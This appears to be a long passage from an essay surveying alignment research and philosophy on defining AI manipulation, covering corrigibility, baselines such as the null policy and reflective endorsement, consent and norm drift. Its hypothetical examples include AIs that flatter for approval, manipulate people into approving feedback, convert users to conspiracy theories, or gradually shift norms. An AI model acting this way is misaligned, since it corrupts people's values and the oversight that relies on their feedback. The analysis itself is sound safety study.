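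The test also requires the AI to know its own aims. A model that learned to flatter people because flattery earned a thumbs up might report that it was trying to help, and might be unable to give a more accurate answer. In experiments with hidden objectives, researchers can check the AI's answer because they know its objective, but an ordinary user has no such knowledge to check against.

Wei Dai's objection is more serious because it doesn't depend on the AI being dishonest. The AI might sincerely tell Christiano that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he should probably value X, and offer to go through the main arguments for and against. But it might give too much weight to some kinds of argument, and its efforts to be clear might also happen to make those arguments very convincing. Christiano could then question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers, and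 still end up valuing the wrong thing.

Christiano replied that people who reflect without an AI also make moral mistakes. He wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, and that is careful about irreversible commitments, as they would be. Wei Dai worried that small errors could still add up. Christiano wants the AI to defer to the user's current values, not their original ones, but Wei Dai pointed out that the AI can itself change those current values. If every conversation moved someone 1% of the remaining distance towards the AI's mistaken view, and nothing moved them back, 100 conversations would take them 63% of the way.

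Christiano's test is useful against an AI with an ulterior motive, at least if the AI is bad at hiding it, but not against a sincere adviser who is wrong. Someone who defines manipulation by its aim can say that this adviser isn't manipulating anyone. That seems correct as a judgement of blame, but it gives little protection to a society that takes most of its advice from one source.

### A good teacher cares what the pupil believes

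In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information and has no preference about what they end up wanting. He says this approach has considerable merit and fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI to discover true and important things, especially about how to make superintelligence safe, and explain them to people, which he thinks will be its most important use.

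Nobody can explain a novel and unintuitive idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. Byrnes expects an AI that didn't care to produce either slop or something incomprehensible. He would prefer one like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and keeps thinking of better ways to correct them. Such an AI deliberately steers people's beliefs, and because people's desires depend partly on their beliefs, it steers their desires too.

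Carroll and colleagues give the everyday example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe because that is its purpose. A path-specific objective that treated those beliefs as delicate would leave it with nothing to do. The students could also have agreed to the arrangement in advance.

Someone defending the aim-based view could answer that teachers do not push a conclusion regardless of whether it is true. A maths teacher wants pupils to believe that there is no largest prime, but would stop teaching the proof if somebody found an error in it. So an AI might be allowed to aim for people to believe what is true, but not for them to believe a particular claim whether or not it is true. Designers could test for this by changing the facts in a simulation and checking whether the AI's lesson changed too.

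This is the best reply to Byrnes, and it works well for questions such as how high a flood would reach. It works less well for the billionaire and his charities, because no fact that a designer could change in a simulation settles how much administrative costs should matter to him. The AI could also follow the rule for every fact it taught and still choose which facts to teach according to the conclusions they would lead to. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover the AI's choice of subject too.

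### Answering only the question asked

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests letting the AI try to change beliefs, but only in certain permitted ways, and usually without looking further ahead than the question someone has asked. The commenter's main example is an AI that helps people draft a model spec, a document describing how a company wants its models to behave. The AI may help them understand whatever bears on their question, but it should not work out how their new beliefs will affect the spec and shape its explanations accordingly. If it fears that the usual reading of some passage would lead to a worse spec, it should leave a note saying so, with arguments a human can follow, instead of slanting the discussion. Later, when people reflect on their values for the long term, AIs might give this kind of guidance only on some factual matters.

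Suppose a voter asks the AI in the town how far the water would have risen in 1962 if the dam had been there. The AI may try one explanation after another until she understands. It is scored only on whether she understands, so it gains nothing from changing her vote, although the answer may well change it. Scoring the AI this way keeps much of what Byrnes wants from a teacher, and would also stop it from choosing its explanations to win the referendum.

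The commenter admits that such an AI would produce more slop than one that cared about the results. Byrnes tentatively adds that people who achieve difficult new things usually care about the result directly. He thinks the climate activists who make a real difference are focused on stopping climate change, not just on being good activists. If AI is similar, an AI that can help make superintelligence safe will care what people do with its explanations. The commenter agrees that such goals could erode the guidelines, but regards that as a somewhat separate problem. Byrnes considers it the central problem because he thinks a useful AI must have such goals.

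Designers would also need a way to tell whether the voter has understood. Relying on her rating would bring back the incentive under which Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate. A short quiz would be safer for facts such as water levels, but no one could write one on how much the town should value its view of the river.

Even a perfectly short-sighted AI has to choose between explanations that are equally clear. It might habitually mention the flooded houses before the cost of the dam, so that thousands of voters heard about the houses first. A test of its aims would find nothing wrong, because the habit would have no connection with the vote. The designers could reduce the effect on the referendum by having the AI choose the order at random each time, so that the influences mostly cancelled out across the town. Armstrong says that his partial remedies, such as making an AI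 indifferent to certain outcomes, could at best turn its influence on a person into a random walk, which usually moves the person much less than a steady push in one direction.

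## The view that manipulation is a departure from what people would have wanted

The AI that always mentions the flooded houses first isn't trying to sway the referendum, but it may still leave the town wanting something it would not otherwise have wanted. This suggests judging influence by its effect on what people want. On this view, an AI manipulates someone if it moves them away from what they would have wanted under some reference condition, or baseline. Researchers have proposed several baselines, and the choice among them greatly affects what an AI may do.

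### If the AI had done nothing

The easiest baseline to state is the null policy, the imagined course in which the AI does nothing. Under this rule, the AI must leave people's values as they would have been without it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, put the rule into a formula in 2024, and Byrnes discusses the proposal in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. If V stands for a person's values, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the null policy, then:

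manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −E(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

E(π) is how much the policy increases the person's power compared with doing nothing, so the numerator exceeds 1 only if the AI has made them less powerful. A person has power here if their actions affect what happens. A queen whose servants read her face and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders has none, because her orders make no difference. "Sim" measures how similar two probability distributions are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they do not overlap. An AI that doesn't change a person's values or reduce their power scores 0.

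Harms leaves open how to measure similarity, but one simple measure is how much the distributions overlap. Suppose a student, left alone, would have a 60% chance of finishing the year caring more about liberty than about equality. An AI teaches her the history of philosophy, and the chance falls to 40%. The distributions overlap by 80%, so the AI scores 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. An AI that produced the same change by flattering her would also score 0.25, provided neither AI reduced her power.

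Harms admits that the measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would approve of on reflection, even by talking with them about the history of philosophy, and says he knows of no better formula. He has since called the whole formalism critically flawed. Byrnes thought Harms's original admission was too mild because the measure could also penalise telling people plain facts, though he later said he may have overstated the point.

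The rule also stops the AI from protecting people. Suppose a cult recruiter is about to visit the student, and without the AI she has a 90% chance of becoming devoted to the cult. The AI warns her, and the chance falls to 10%. The distributions overlap by 20%, and the AI scores 4, sixteen times its score for teaching philosophy. If she missed the visit because she was talking to the AI, the AI could bring its score back to 0 by recruiting her itself. Harms accepts that his formula could have both kinds of result.

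To fix this, he suggests imagining that the AI freezes for a moment instead of permanently. The student's values would then be roughly what they are now, and the AI could build her a fortress against recruiters if she asked for one. This removes the worst results. But the comparison resets at every moment to the values she has by then, so an AI that shifted her values a little each day would receive only a small penalty each time, and nothing would draw her back to her original values.

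### Blue shoes for everyone

In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, tests for manipulation by asking what people with different goals would do after dealing with the same AI. The test doesn't depend on what would happen if the AI were silent. By this test, an AI has manipulated shoppers if they all buy blue shoes whatever they wanted at first, but not if those who like red shoes buy red ones and those who like blue buy blue.

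This test permits much that the null policy forbids. For example, the AI may tell shoppers which soles wear out quickly, since each shopper will use the information for her own purposes. The test would also count the adviser with ten true considerations as manipulative if it led everybody to A.

A warning can look like manipulation on this test. If the dye in the red shoes burns the skin, nearly every shopper warned about it will buy blue. Turner's account can distinguish this from manipulation, because a shopper who wanted burned feet would still buy red. The warning also helps people achieve most goals they might have, whereas Turner expects manipulation to make a wide range of goals harder to achieve.

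Arguments that change people's goals are a harder case. Suppose an AI had talked with Americans in 1800 and left both slaveholders and abolitionists convinced that slavery was wrong. Their final views would not have depended on their initial views, so this would count as manipulation under the test, however good the arguments were.

The test can also miss partial steering. Turner's formal measure of how far a human can determine an AI's later behaviour uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information can also measure the link between shoppers' wishes and their purchases. Suppose 50 shoppers want red shoes and 50 want blue. If they all get what they want, a shopper's purchase reveals one bit about her original wish. If they all buy blue, it reveals nothing. If the AI talks only 10 of the 50 who wanted red into buying blue, a purchase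 still reveals 0.61 bits, even though the AI has changed the choice of a tenth of all the shoppers. That is more than thirty times the share of voters who could have reversed the result in Mississippi.

An AI that always sold people the opposite colour would also score a full bit. Turner points out that an AI could similarly satisfy his own measure by doing the reverse of whatever the human specified. He offers the measure as a way to think about one part of corrigibility, and says it would not be safe for a smart AI to optimise.

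### What people would conclude on reflection

Someone defending the conversation about slavery would probably say that the slaveholders would have come to the same view if they had thought about it properly. Byrnes considers a baseline of this kind, which is what a person would eventually work out alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By that standard, an AI counsels people if it moves them towards that conclusion and manipulates them if it moves them away.

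Reflective endorsement fits ordinary judgements much better than the null policy does. It allows the AI to teach philosophy and to warn the student about the cult, provided she would be glad of both after thinking them over. But Byrnes doubts that reflection has a well-defined result, since a person with infinite time to reflect might go mad. He also asks how many people would reach true beliefs even under ideal conditions, and whether anyone else would be happy with their conclusions.

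The order of a person's experiences could matter too. A woman torn between her duties to her family and to strangers might decide for her family if she first spent a year nursing her father, and for strangers if she first spent that year in a refugee camp. Both seem to be good conditions for thinking it through. An AI that could foresee both results could pick the one it preferred and arrange her year accordingly, and on this view it would still be giving counsel.

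It is also hard to say which powers a person should have while reflecting. A believer with full control over his own mind might begin by making his faith unshakeable, and all his later conclusions would follow from that. People cannot do this at present, and their reflection may work better because they can't.

Even if reflection had a single result, the rule would judge influence only by the choice it leads to. Irving could lie to Tonya to keep her away from her abusive partner, and if she would have chosen to stay away on reflection, the lie would count as counsel rather than manipulation. Asking her afterwards would not reveal the wrong. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed, so somebody has to judge the influence in advance.

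### Averaging over possible selves

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu sketch a method that doesn't require anyone to know where reflection will lead. A person judges only the next day or so, and chooses which of her possible selves tomorrow she would most like to make her decisions. That version chooses the next one, and so on through many steps. Meanwhile, the AI keeps people safe and acquires resources that later versions can use once they know what they want.

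Someone looking one day ahead can tell whether she will have eaten, but not whether somebody will have subtly changed her values. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give the example of a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides to devote herself to making them, and nothing in her deliberation looks wrong. But she could have seen many other advertisements, with no strong preference among them beforehand, and almost all the versions of her who saw a different one think the paperclip plan is bad. So they suggest averaging over the possible worlds that looked equally good to her in advance, and acting on what her possible selves would approve of in aggregate. The AI doesn't need to know how the advertisement worked, or even that anybody manipulated her.

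A simple model shows how the averaging works. Suppose a woman's preference for cats over dogs starts at 0. On day t, a chance event moves it up or down by 1/2ᵗ with equal probability, so the first three moves are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. After three days there are eight equally likely versions of her. Four prefer cats, by 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and four prefer dogs by the same amounts.

Suppose an AI is considering whether to fill her house with cats. Each version of her values this at her preference for cats minus 1/4, for the expense and the mess. If a cat-food company has secretly arranged all three events, the actual woman has a preference of 7/8 and values the cats at 5/8. But the eight versions' preferences average 0, so the average value of the cats is −1/4, and the AI doesn't fill the house with them.

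The result depends heavily on when the averaging starts, because the first event counts for as much as all the later ones combined. Suppose the company arranged only that event, and the AI began averaging on the second day. Every version it considered would start from a preference of 1/2, the average preference would be 1/2, and the cats would be worth 1/4, so the AI would buy them.

Averaging also fails if most of the alternatives contain the same influence. Two companies might both want to sell cat food, with each ready to step in if the other failed. The woman would then love cats in nearly every possible world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would widen the comparison to include other actions an adversary could have taken, but they aren't sure anyone could get an AI to answer such questions.

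They give their own counterexample, in which humans reason well only in roughly the air they are used to and slowly go mad in most other atmospheres. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would conclude that the mad versions of people were right. They therefore treat the average as a default, which gives way if one situation is the most like the conditions humans are adapted to. This exception is sensible for air but less helpful for arguments and ideas, since nobody is adapted to conversation with a superintelligence.

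A friend's excellent argument would fare no better than the advertisement. If only one in a thousand possible versions of the woman hears it, the other 999 will outweigh her. To avoid this, she has to decide beforehand that she wants this friend to influence her, so she needs some idea of whom to trust.

### Which future opinions to trust

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that rational people trust their future selves. Spohn (2023) states this reflection principle as a rule about probabilities. If P₁ stands for today's probabilities and P₂ for tomorrow's, then:

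P₁(A | P₂(A) = p) = p

So if you know that you will be 90% sure of something tomorrow, you should be 90% sure of it today. It roughly follows, as Briggs puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, that your present confidence in anything should equal your expected future confidence. The woman with the cats meets a similar condition while the events are random, because her preference today equals the average of what it might be tomorrow. Once she learns that the company has arranged the events, she can foresee that her preference will end up at 7/8. She must then either adopt that preference now or stop trusting her future self.

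People are often right not to trust their future judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) says that his critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgement. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski adds more ordinary cases. A year from now, you will be a poor authority on what you ate yesterday, and a court may refuse to enforce a contract that you signed while drunk.

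Demski uses these failures to separate endorsement from legitimacy. Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects to adopt it once she learns what it is. Reasoning is legitimate if she *should* endorse it. An AI that maximised endorsement would probably find and exploit some flaw in how people decide whom to trust.

The distinction also affects whether people can correct an AI. Suppose that an AI completely trusts the opinions it will hold after future training. If it foresees that people will teach it that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today, as they would want. But it might also manipulate people into giving feedback that approves of the manipulation, then treat that feedback as evidence that it acted well. Demski would train the AI to disregard feedback obtained in illegitimate ways, so that it could not use manipulation to gain support for its plans.

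To do that, the AI has to recognise manipulation. Demski lists dozens of marks of good reasoning, for instance that the argument is valid, it has survived attempts to disprove it, nobody produced it to reach a set conclusion, and no equally good argument supports the opposite. He suspects that no simple theory covers them all, and wants humans and AIs to improve their understanding together. This might work if an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy reliably moved towards a better one. But he concedes that ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing some could be catastrophic. A commenter adds that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, and could lead them to different conclusions.

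Demski's list describes well what one would want from an adviser. But it is circular as a definition of manipulation, because the AI has to identify which influences corrupt people's judgement before it can tell which of their judgements to trust.

### Permission in advance

Before reaching the sirens, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. A rule of prior consent would similarly let an AI change what people want only in ways they have already agreed to. Therapy often works like this. If a man asks a therapist to rid him of his fear of flying, nobody calls the treatment manipulation, even if it relies more on habit than argument.

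Consenting to a change is different from wanting its result. In one of Harms's examples, a man would like to wake up on Tuesday wanting to exercise, but on Monday he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that served his wishes about his future values might go ahead anyway, but one that needed his permission could not.

The man who is afraid of flying can describe the change he wants and check whether he got it. Armstrong's billionaire can't, because he is asking the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. He could agree to a method instead, such as hearing the best case for each of five charities, but the valet would still choose the five. Or he could agree to a certain amount of influence, about as much as an ordinary teacher would have. That would limit the damage, but the valet could still use all of that influence to push him toward one conclusion.

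An AI can also influence whether people consent. It could change someone's politics by first making her curious about the other side, then waiting for her to ask about it. People may withdraw their consent, too. Ulysses begged his crew to untie him and they were right to refuse, but a patient who tells a therapist to stop is usually entitled to have the treatment end. The AI's designers would have to say how it should tell these two kinds of request apart.

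Consent by individuals doesn't settle what an AI may do to a town. Suppose each of the 2,000 opponents of the dam who listened to the AI had first agreed to let it change their minds. The 4,000 opponents who never spoke to it would still have lost the vote without agreeing to anything. People don't ordinarily need their neighbours' permission to listen to a campaigner, but the town could use its usual procedures to decide how an AI may campaign, just as many countries regulate campaign spending. That would respect the town's self-governance better than thousands of private agreements.

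### Eight objectives for Bob

The 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, which introduced Bob and the conspiracy theories, compares eight objectives for an AI that can change the preferences it serves. Several are baselines of the kinds already described. Suppose the AI has ten opportunities to show Bob the theories. As before, he rates being shown them at −100 until the first showing converts him and at +100 afterwards, and he rates doing nothing at 0.

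| What the AI tries to satisfy | What it does to Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences as they are at each moment | Converts him, scoring 800 | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The preferences he ends up with | Converts him, scoring 1,000 | A brainwashed person approves of everything that happened |
| The preferences he started with | Nothing, since ten showings would score −1,000 | The AI ignores any later change of mind, however sensible |
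| The preferences he would have had without the AI | Nothing | The AI follows harmful changes that were coming anyway, and may serve wishes he no longer has |
| His preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Nothing | Inaction is often the only behaviour left |
| His preferences right now, with no thought for later | Nothing, since the first showing would score −100 | The AI may still change him by accident, and cannot plan anything that takes time |
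| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on which Bob they choose | Somebody has to know which set is correct |
| Every version of him, each of whom must like the result at least as much as inaction | Nothing | A single dissenting version can block any improvement |

Under five of the eight objectives, the AI would leave Bob alone, as most people would want, but it would also deny the child her piano lessons. Under two others, it would provide the lessons but also convert Bob. The AI can treat the two cases differently only under the set of preferences its designers chose. This works because somebody has already decided that the pianist's later preferences are better than her earlier ones and that Bob's are worse.

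### Whether a baseline requires knowing human values

Armstrong thinks something like this is unavoidable. In *The limits of corrigibility*, he argues that if an AI could lead people anywhere by agreeable means, we could judge it only by the outcome, comparing what it got a person to do, believe or value with some idealised version of what that should have been. But an AI that can work out the ideal has already done almost all the work of finding out what humans truly value. Armstrong asks why it should not then pursue those values directly, since corrigibility would add little.

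He allows that the AI might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or that it might know what a person's values depend on without knowing the values themselves. For example, one might know that somebody ought to value whatever is in a certain safe without seeing inside it.

Even so, Armstrong's claim is too strong for some of these baselines. An AI doesn't need to know what anyone truly values to predict what people would do, as the null policy and the shoe test require, or to ask for consent. But these rules forbid some good changes, permit some bad ones, or leave the billionaire without the help he wants. Averaging over possible selves requires less than a full account of human values, but it does require a view about which conditions are good for human thinking. Armstrong's claim is most convincing for rules that try to separate all the good changes from the bad, as reflective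 endorsement and legitimacy do.

His final step doesn't follow so easily. If Yudkowsky is right that people want to steer their own lives, even an AI that had worked out their values would have a reason not to simply pursue them.

### The original person or the current one

A baseline also needs a starting date, as the example of the woman with the cats shows. If a company arranged the first event, then by the second day she really prefers cats by a half. An AI that serves her current self will take that preference as given. An AI that serves her original self will still treat her as undecided, even after she has happily kept cats for twenty years.

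Wei Dai raised this question in his exchange with Christiano about Armstrong's essay. Christiano hopes that a roughly corrigible AI will become more corrigible, because people will notice its remaining faults and it will accept their corrections. He calls this a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. Wei Dai argued that there is no such basin around the person as they originally were. Once the AI has convinced someone to accept a mistaken view, they no longer object to it, and nothing pushes the AI back towards what they first believed. There may be a basin around the person as they are now, but the AI can move it by changing their views.

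Christiano chose the current person because no other choice gives a basin at all. He accepted that the AI, the person and everything else in the world would keep moving the basin. He wants people to be no worse off than if they had reflected normally. The chain of delegates in *Eliciting latent knowledge* follows the same idea, with each day's self judging only the next. Christiano, Cotra and Xu admit that small errors at each step could send the chain off course, but they regard this risk as essentially inevitable because people already choose day by day what sort of person to become.

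Wei Dai was not satisfied, partly because people might not be able to remain so cautious about their values while the rest of intellectual life was moving very fast. He said he was asking only for an AI as competent in philosophy as in science and persuasion, not for one that never made moral mistakes. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, separate from corrigibility, but gave it significantly lower priority. He connected it with a more general danger he considered especially important, that AI may be relatively better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. A persuader can often see within minutes whether an argument has worked, but it may take generations to find out whether people should have wanted a change in their values.

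## The view that manipulation has no precise definition

The definitions based on mental processes, aims and baselines all get some ordinary cases wrong. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes looks for what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition so exact that even a very capable AI, however much it learned, could not obey it and still do what people meant to forbid. Byrnes's current guess is that manipulation has no True Name, or at least none that would help anyone build a safe AI. It is also possible that the right definition exists and people have not found it yet.

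### Tracing an action back to someone's free will

If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, most people would say that it was really Bob's doing, even though Ahmed decided to press it. Byrnes thinks people judge this by tracing the causes of the action back until they reach somebody's free will. They conclude that Ahmed acted for himself if they stop at his free will, and that Bob manipulated him if they trace the action through Ahmed to Bob. Similarly, people hold someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank at least partly responsible, because the robbery began with what the trickster wanted.

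The search for causes has to stop somewhere, and Byrnes argues that people stop at the will, which they treat as uncaused. He traces this to a habit of mistaking feelings for properties of things. People often call birthdays exciting, for example, when the excitement is their own. Likewise, when a person or an animal keeps surprising them, they take unpredictability to be part of its nature. Some surprising behaviour still has a predictable result. Nobody can foresee each movement of a man's hand as he reaches for his coffee, but anyone can foresee that he will drink it. People therefore say that he wants the coffee, and the wanting seems to begin with him. Byrnes says that people, at least in mainstream Western culture, think of themselves in the same way, as a self that wants things and that nothing else controls.

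If people think this way, explaining a desire will seem to make it less their own. A woman who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her hungry may feel a little like a puppet, especially if the hormone predicts her behavior well. But every desire has causes in a person's biology, upbringing and surroundings, so the causes of the button press go back further than Ahmed or Bob.

People can keep this mistaken picture partly because they seldom know the causes in detail. Byrnes expects advanced AIs to know far more of them and to form concepts that match reality. An AI that could predict how each remark would change Ahmed's desires would see him as a system that responds to its circumstances like any other. Byrnes compares the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who can choose not to think about where the rocks will end up but cannot let them decide for themselves. The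 AI might still want not to manipulate Ahmed, but it would not find an uncaused will in him that it could leave alone.

An AI could keep the mistaken picture anyway, as people do. Byrnes says the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, and this would not stop him from working at NASA. But he would use physics to plot a spacecraft's course and ignore that impression. An AI might similarly have a human idea of manipulation but ignore it when planning conversations, because it had a better model of people. Byrnes allows that an early AI with human intuitions about free will might do a lot of good before this became a problem.

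But better knowledge doesn't always make a concept useless. Temperature is helpful because nobody can follow every particle in a cup of tea, but someone who could would still be able to work out the temperature and use it to predict which way heat would flow. Abram Demski suggests that agency may also be a concept for observers with limited knowledge. On his account, an agent is something whose results are easier to predict than its actions, like the man with the coffee. Byrnes replies that this would not identify manipulation. If an AI brainwashed a woman into wanting paperclips, and she then thought of an ingenious way to make them, she would still be an agent by this definition.

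### Whether people's judgements depend on uncaused choices

Some evidence supports Byrnes's account of what people imagine. When researchers describe a world in which earlier causes determine everything, people often say its inhabitants still have free will. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues found in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* that people said this largely because they had read undetermined choices into the description.

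But people may hold this picture without relying on it. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) tried six ways of threatening people's belief in free will, and none affected how much they blamed wrongdoers. Their blame did depend on whether they thought the wrongdoer had been able to choose. These experiments were about blame, but if judgements of manipulation work in the same way, Ahmed's ability to choose may matter more than whether his will had a cause. A perfect predictor could measure some such abilities, such as whether he would have left the button alone if he had known what it did. But we would still have to tell it which abilities count, since Othello was able to choose too.

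### Words of approval and disapproval

People also use "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they dislike. Byrnes calls such a pair an emotive conjugation, as in "I am firm, you are stubborn, he is pig-headed". He thinks this habit fits with the intuitions about free will, since people tend to regard a desire they are happy with as their own and one they are unhappy with as an urge that interferes with their will.

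People who become skilled at changing what others want seldom think of themselves as manipulators. They call it inspiration, charismatic leadership or, as in the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, influence. Byrnes fears that an AI would do the same. It might sincerely want not to manipulate anyone, yet steer people towards its own goal and think of this as helpful counsel.

However, "manipulative" must mean more than that the speaker disapproves. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that moral arguments should identify facts that give people good reasons to condemn something. If calling Irving manipulative meant only that the speaker disapproved of him, it could not be a reason to disapprove. People also recognise some manipulation that they do not mind. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, and gives the example of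 calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes well.

### An AI that follows norms while changing them

If people's approval determines what counts as manipulation, an AI that can change what they approve of can also change what it is allowed to do. Byrnes thinks an AI that wants people to feel pleasure might eventually achieve that goal this way, even if it also wants to respect their norms.

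Suppose people spend an average of one hour a day using a device that produces pure pleasure, and nobody objects if the AI encourages them to use it for 5% longer than the average. If the AI does this every year and people always agree, the average will double in about 14 years, and after 66 years people will be using the device all day. The AI will have obeyed the norm throughout, without necessarily planning the result. If the average had instead been equally likely to rise or fall by about 5% each year, it would typically have ended up between 40 minutes and an hour and a half over the same period.

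In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes presents the question as a conversation between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that the part of the AI that cares about norms would notice the long-term pattern and object to it. The pessimist replies that human culture has drifted for centuries with barely any forethought. The optimist answers that this happened because nobody was in charge, whereas a single dominant AI could look ahead.

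The optimist also argues that the strength of the AI's desire for people's pleasure can be adjusted. There should be some level between having no effect and overwhelming everything else at which the desire does some good. Byrnes now thinks he was wrong to treat the problem as unsolvable in principle, but he still thinks it could cause failure in practice, and he doesn't know what the right strength is.

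The optimist's argument is weaker over long periods. If a milder desire raised the use of the device by only 1% a year, people would still end up using it all day after 320 years. A milder desire only delays this result unless something counteracts it. Designers could counteract it by permanently fixing some values, such as that torture is bad. But Byrnes worries that fixed values would prevent moral progress and might fail badly in a world that technology had transformed. He leans towards leaving values open and trusting the AI to use its foresight to preserve what is important to it. This would protect human self-governance only if it was important to the AI that people change their norms themselves, and if the AI could distinguish contributing to their debates from deciding them.

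### A family of cases with nothing in common

Some philosophers also deny that manipulation has a precise definition, but for a different reason. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman listed features associated with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, playing on non-rational impulses and hindering rational deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that none of these is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. For example, Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him rather than pressuring him, while a teenager can manipulate through nagging, a form of pressure that doesn't require deception.

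Cohen developed a more elaborate view in 2025. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor. To call an influence manipulation is to see the manipulator as operating a person like a machine. Cohen lists six features that make the metaphor more fitting, and one could apply them to three familiar cases roughly as follows:

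| Feature | Iago | The nagging teenager | The honest AI in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to influence the person as one operates a machine | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Gets into the person's head | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| Exploits psychological vulnerabilities | Yes, jealousy | Yes, tiredness | Depends on the arguments it picks |
| Is not transparent | Yes | No | Open about its purpose but not its methods |
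| Has effects the person does not want | Yes | Yes | For voters who would regret their vote |
| Differs from what one would expect in the situation | Yes, from a trusted friend | No | Yes, since no ordinary campaigner persuades 95% of listeners |

Iago is a clear case of manipulation, and the other two cases lie between him and an influence with none of these features. Cohen holds that no sharp boundary divides manipulation from other influence. This explains why people disagree about the honest AI in the town even though none of them misunderstands the word. It also explains why each simpler definition seems right about some cases, since each picks out one or two features of the cluster.

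Byrnes's claim goes further than Ackerman's or Cohen's, because he fears that a superintelligence would lose the distinction between manipulation and other influence altogether. Cohen's metaphor helps explain this fear. Treating people like machines is objectionable only if they are not simply machines, and an AI that could predict them perfectly might conclude that they are. The lack of a sharp boundary would not by itself cause this problem. Someone who knew everyone's exact height could still use the word "tall", and on Cohen's account, a superintelligence might judge better than any human how closely an influence resembled the clear cases of manipulation.

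### Describing manipulation without free will

Several commenters on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* deny that the concept of manipulation depends on uncaused free will. One describes deception using two agents, H and A, each with preferences. A tells H something false or incomplete, and H predictably forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that furthers A's preferences. This description fits the case of Bob and the button, and an AI could apply it better than a human because it would know more about what H would believe.

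Byrnes replied that free will was meant to be only part of his argument. He is practically certain that "sock" could in principle have an exact definition, even though he couldn't write one. His discussion of free will is meant to show that nobody can be as certain that manipulation could. This claim is more modest than his title suggests, and the description of H and A doesn't refute it, because the description covers false beliefs but not changes in what H wants. The commenter is also troubled by how changeable people are, and isn't sure what to do about it.

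Another commenter points out that control theory can describe wanting precisely. A system controls for something if it acts to bring that thing closer to a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Byrnes agrees that such notions exist and overlap with the ordinary idea of wanting. But they don't determine which changes to a person's wants are acceptable. If a guest turns a thermostat from 20 degrees to 25, we can use control theory to predict what the thermostat will do next, but not to decide whether it was acceptable for the guest to change the setting without asking.

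A third commenter thinks the ordinary concept of manipulation is precise once we understand that it evolved to track whose interests an action serves. On this view, persuading someone of something is counsel if it is good for them, manipulation if it is good for the persuader and bad for them, and stupidity if it is bad for both. This is a plausible account of why people care about the difference between counsel and manipulation. But it would be a poor rule for an AI, because the commenter measures interests by evolutionary success, which few people make their main aim in life, and because it would allow the AI to trick people for their own good.

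### Why minds might need a rule against manipulation

Wentworth thinks there probably is a precise concept of manipulation, even though nobody can state it yet. He observes that problems divide into smaller problems, so a natural way to build a general intelligence is to use a problem-solving module that can pass each part of a problem to another copy of itself. One module might reach its own goal more easily by overwriting another's goal, so that both worked on the same thing. But if modules did this all the time, the system could never solve anything complicated, so it would need something that stopped them from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural solution, which humans may already use without understanding it.

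Wentworth and David Lorell describe what such a solution might involve in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), using the example of cooks who share a kitchen. A cook who takes some eggs for a cake has to leave the rest where the other cooks will look, or tell them where the eggs are. In general, someone pursuing one part of a shared task has to be predictable, keep the others informed and avoid making the others' parts harder. Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds a lot like corrigibility.

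Byrnes doubts that minds consist of such separate modules. He imagines having ten minutes to dry a wool sweater that he wants to wear to look nice. Only the dryer's hottest setting would be fast enough, but it would shrink the sweater. A separate drying module might solve this by deleting the goal of looking nice. Byrnes says people don't do this because they keep the larger goal at the back of their minds, just as someone examining one corner of a painting still sees it as part of the whole. The only lesson he draws for AI is that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop any idea that would bother the supervisor, which many people already consider the obvious plan.

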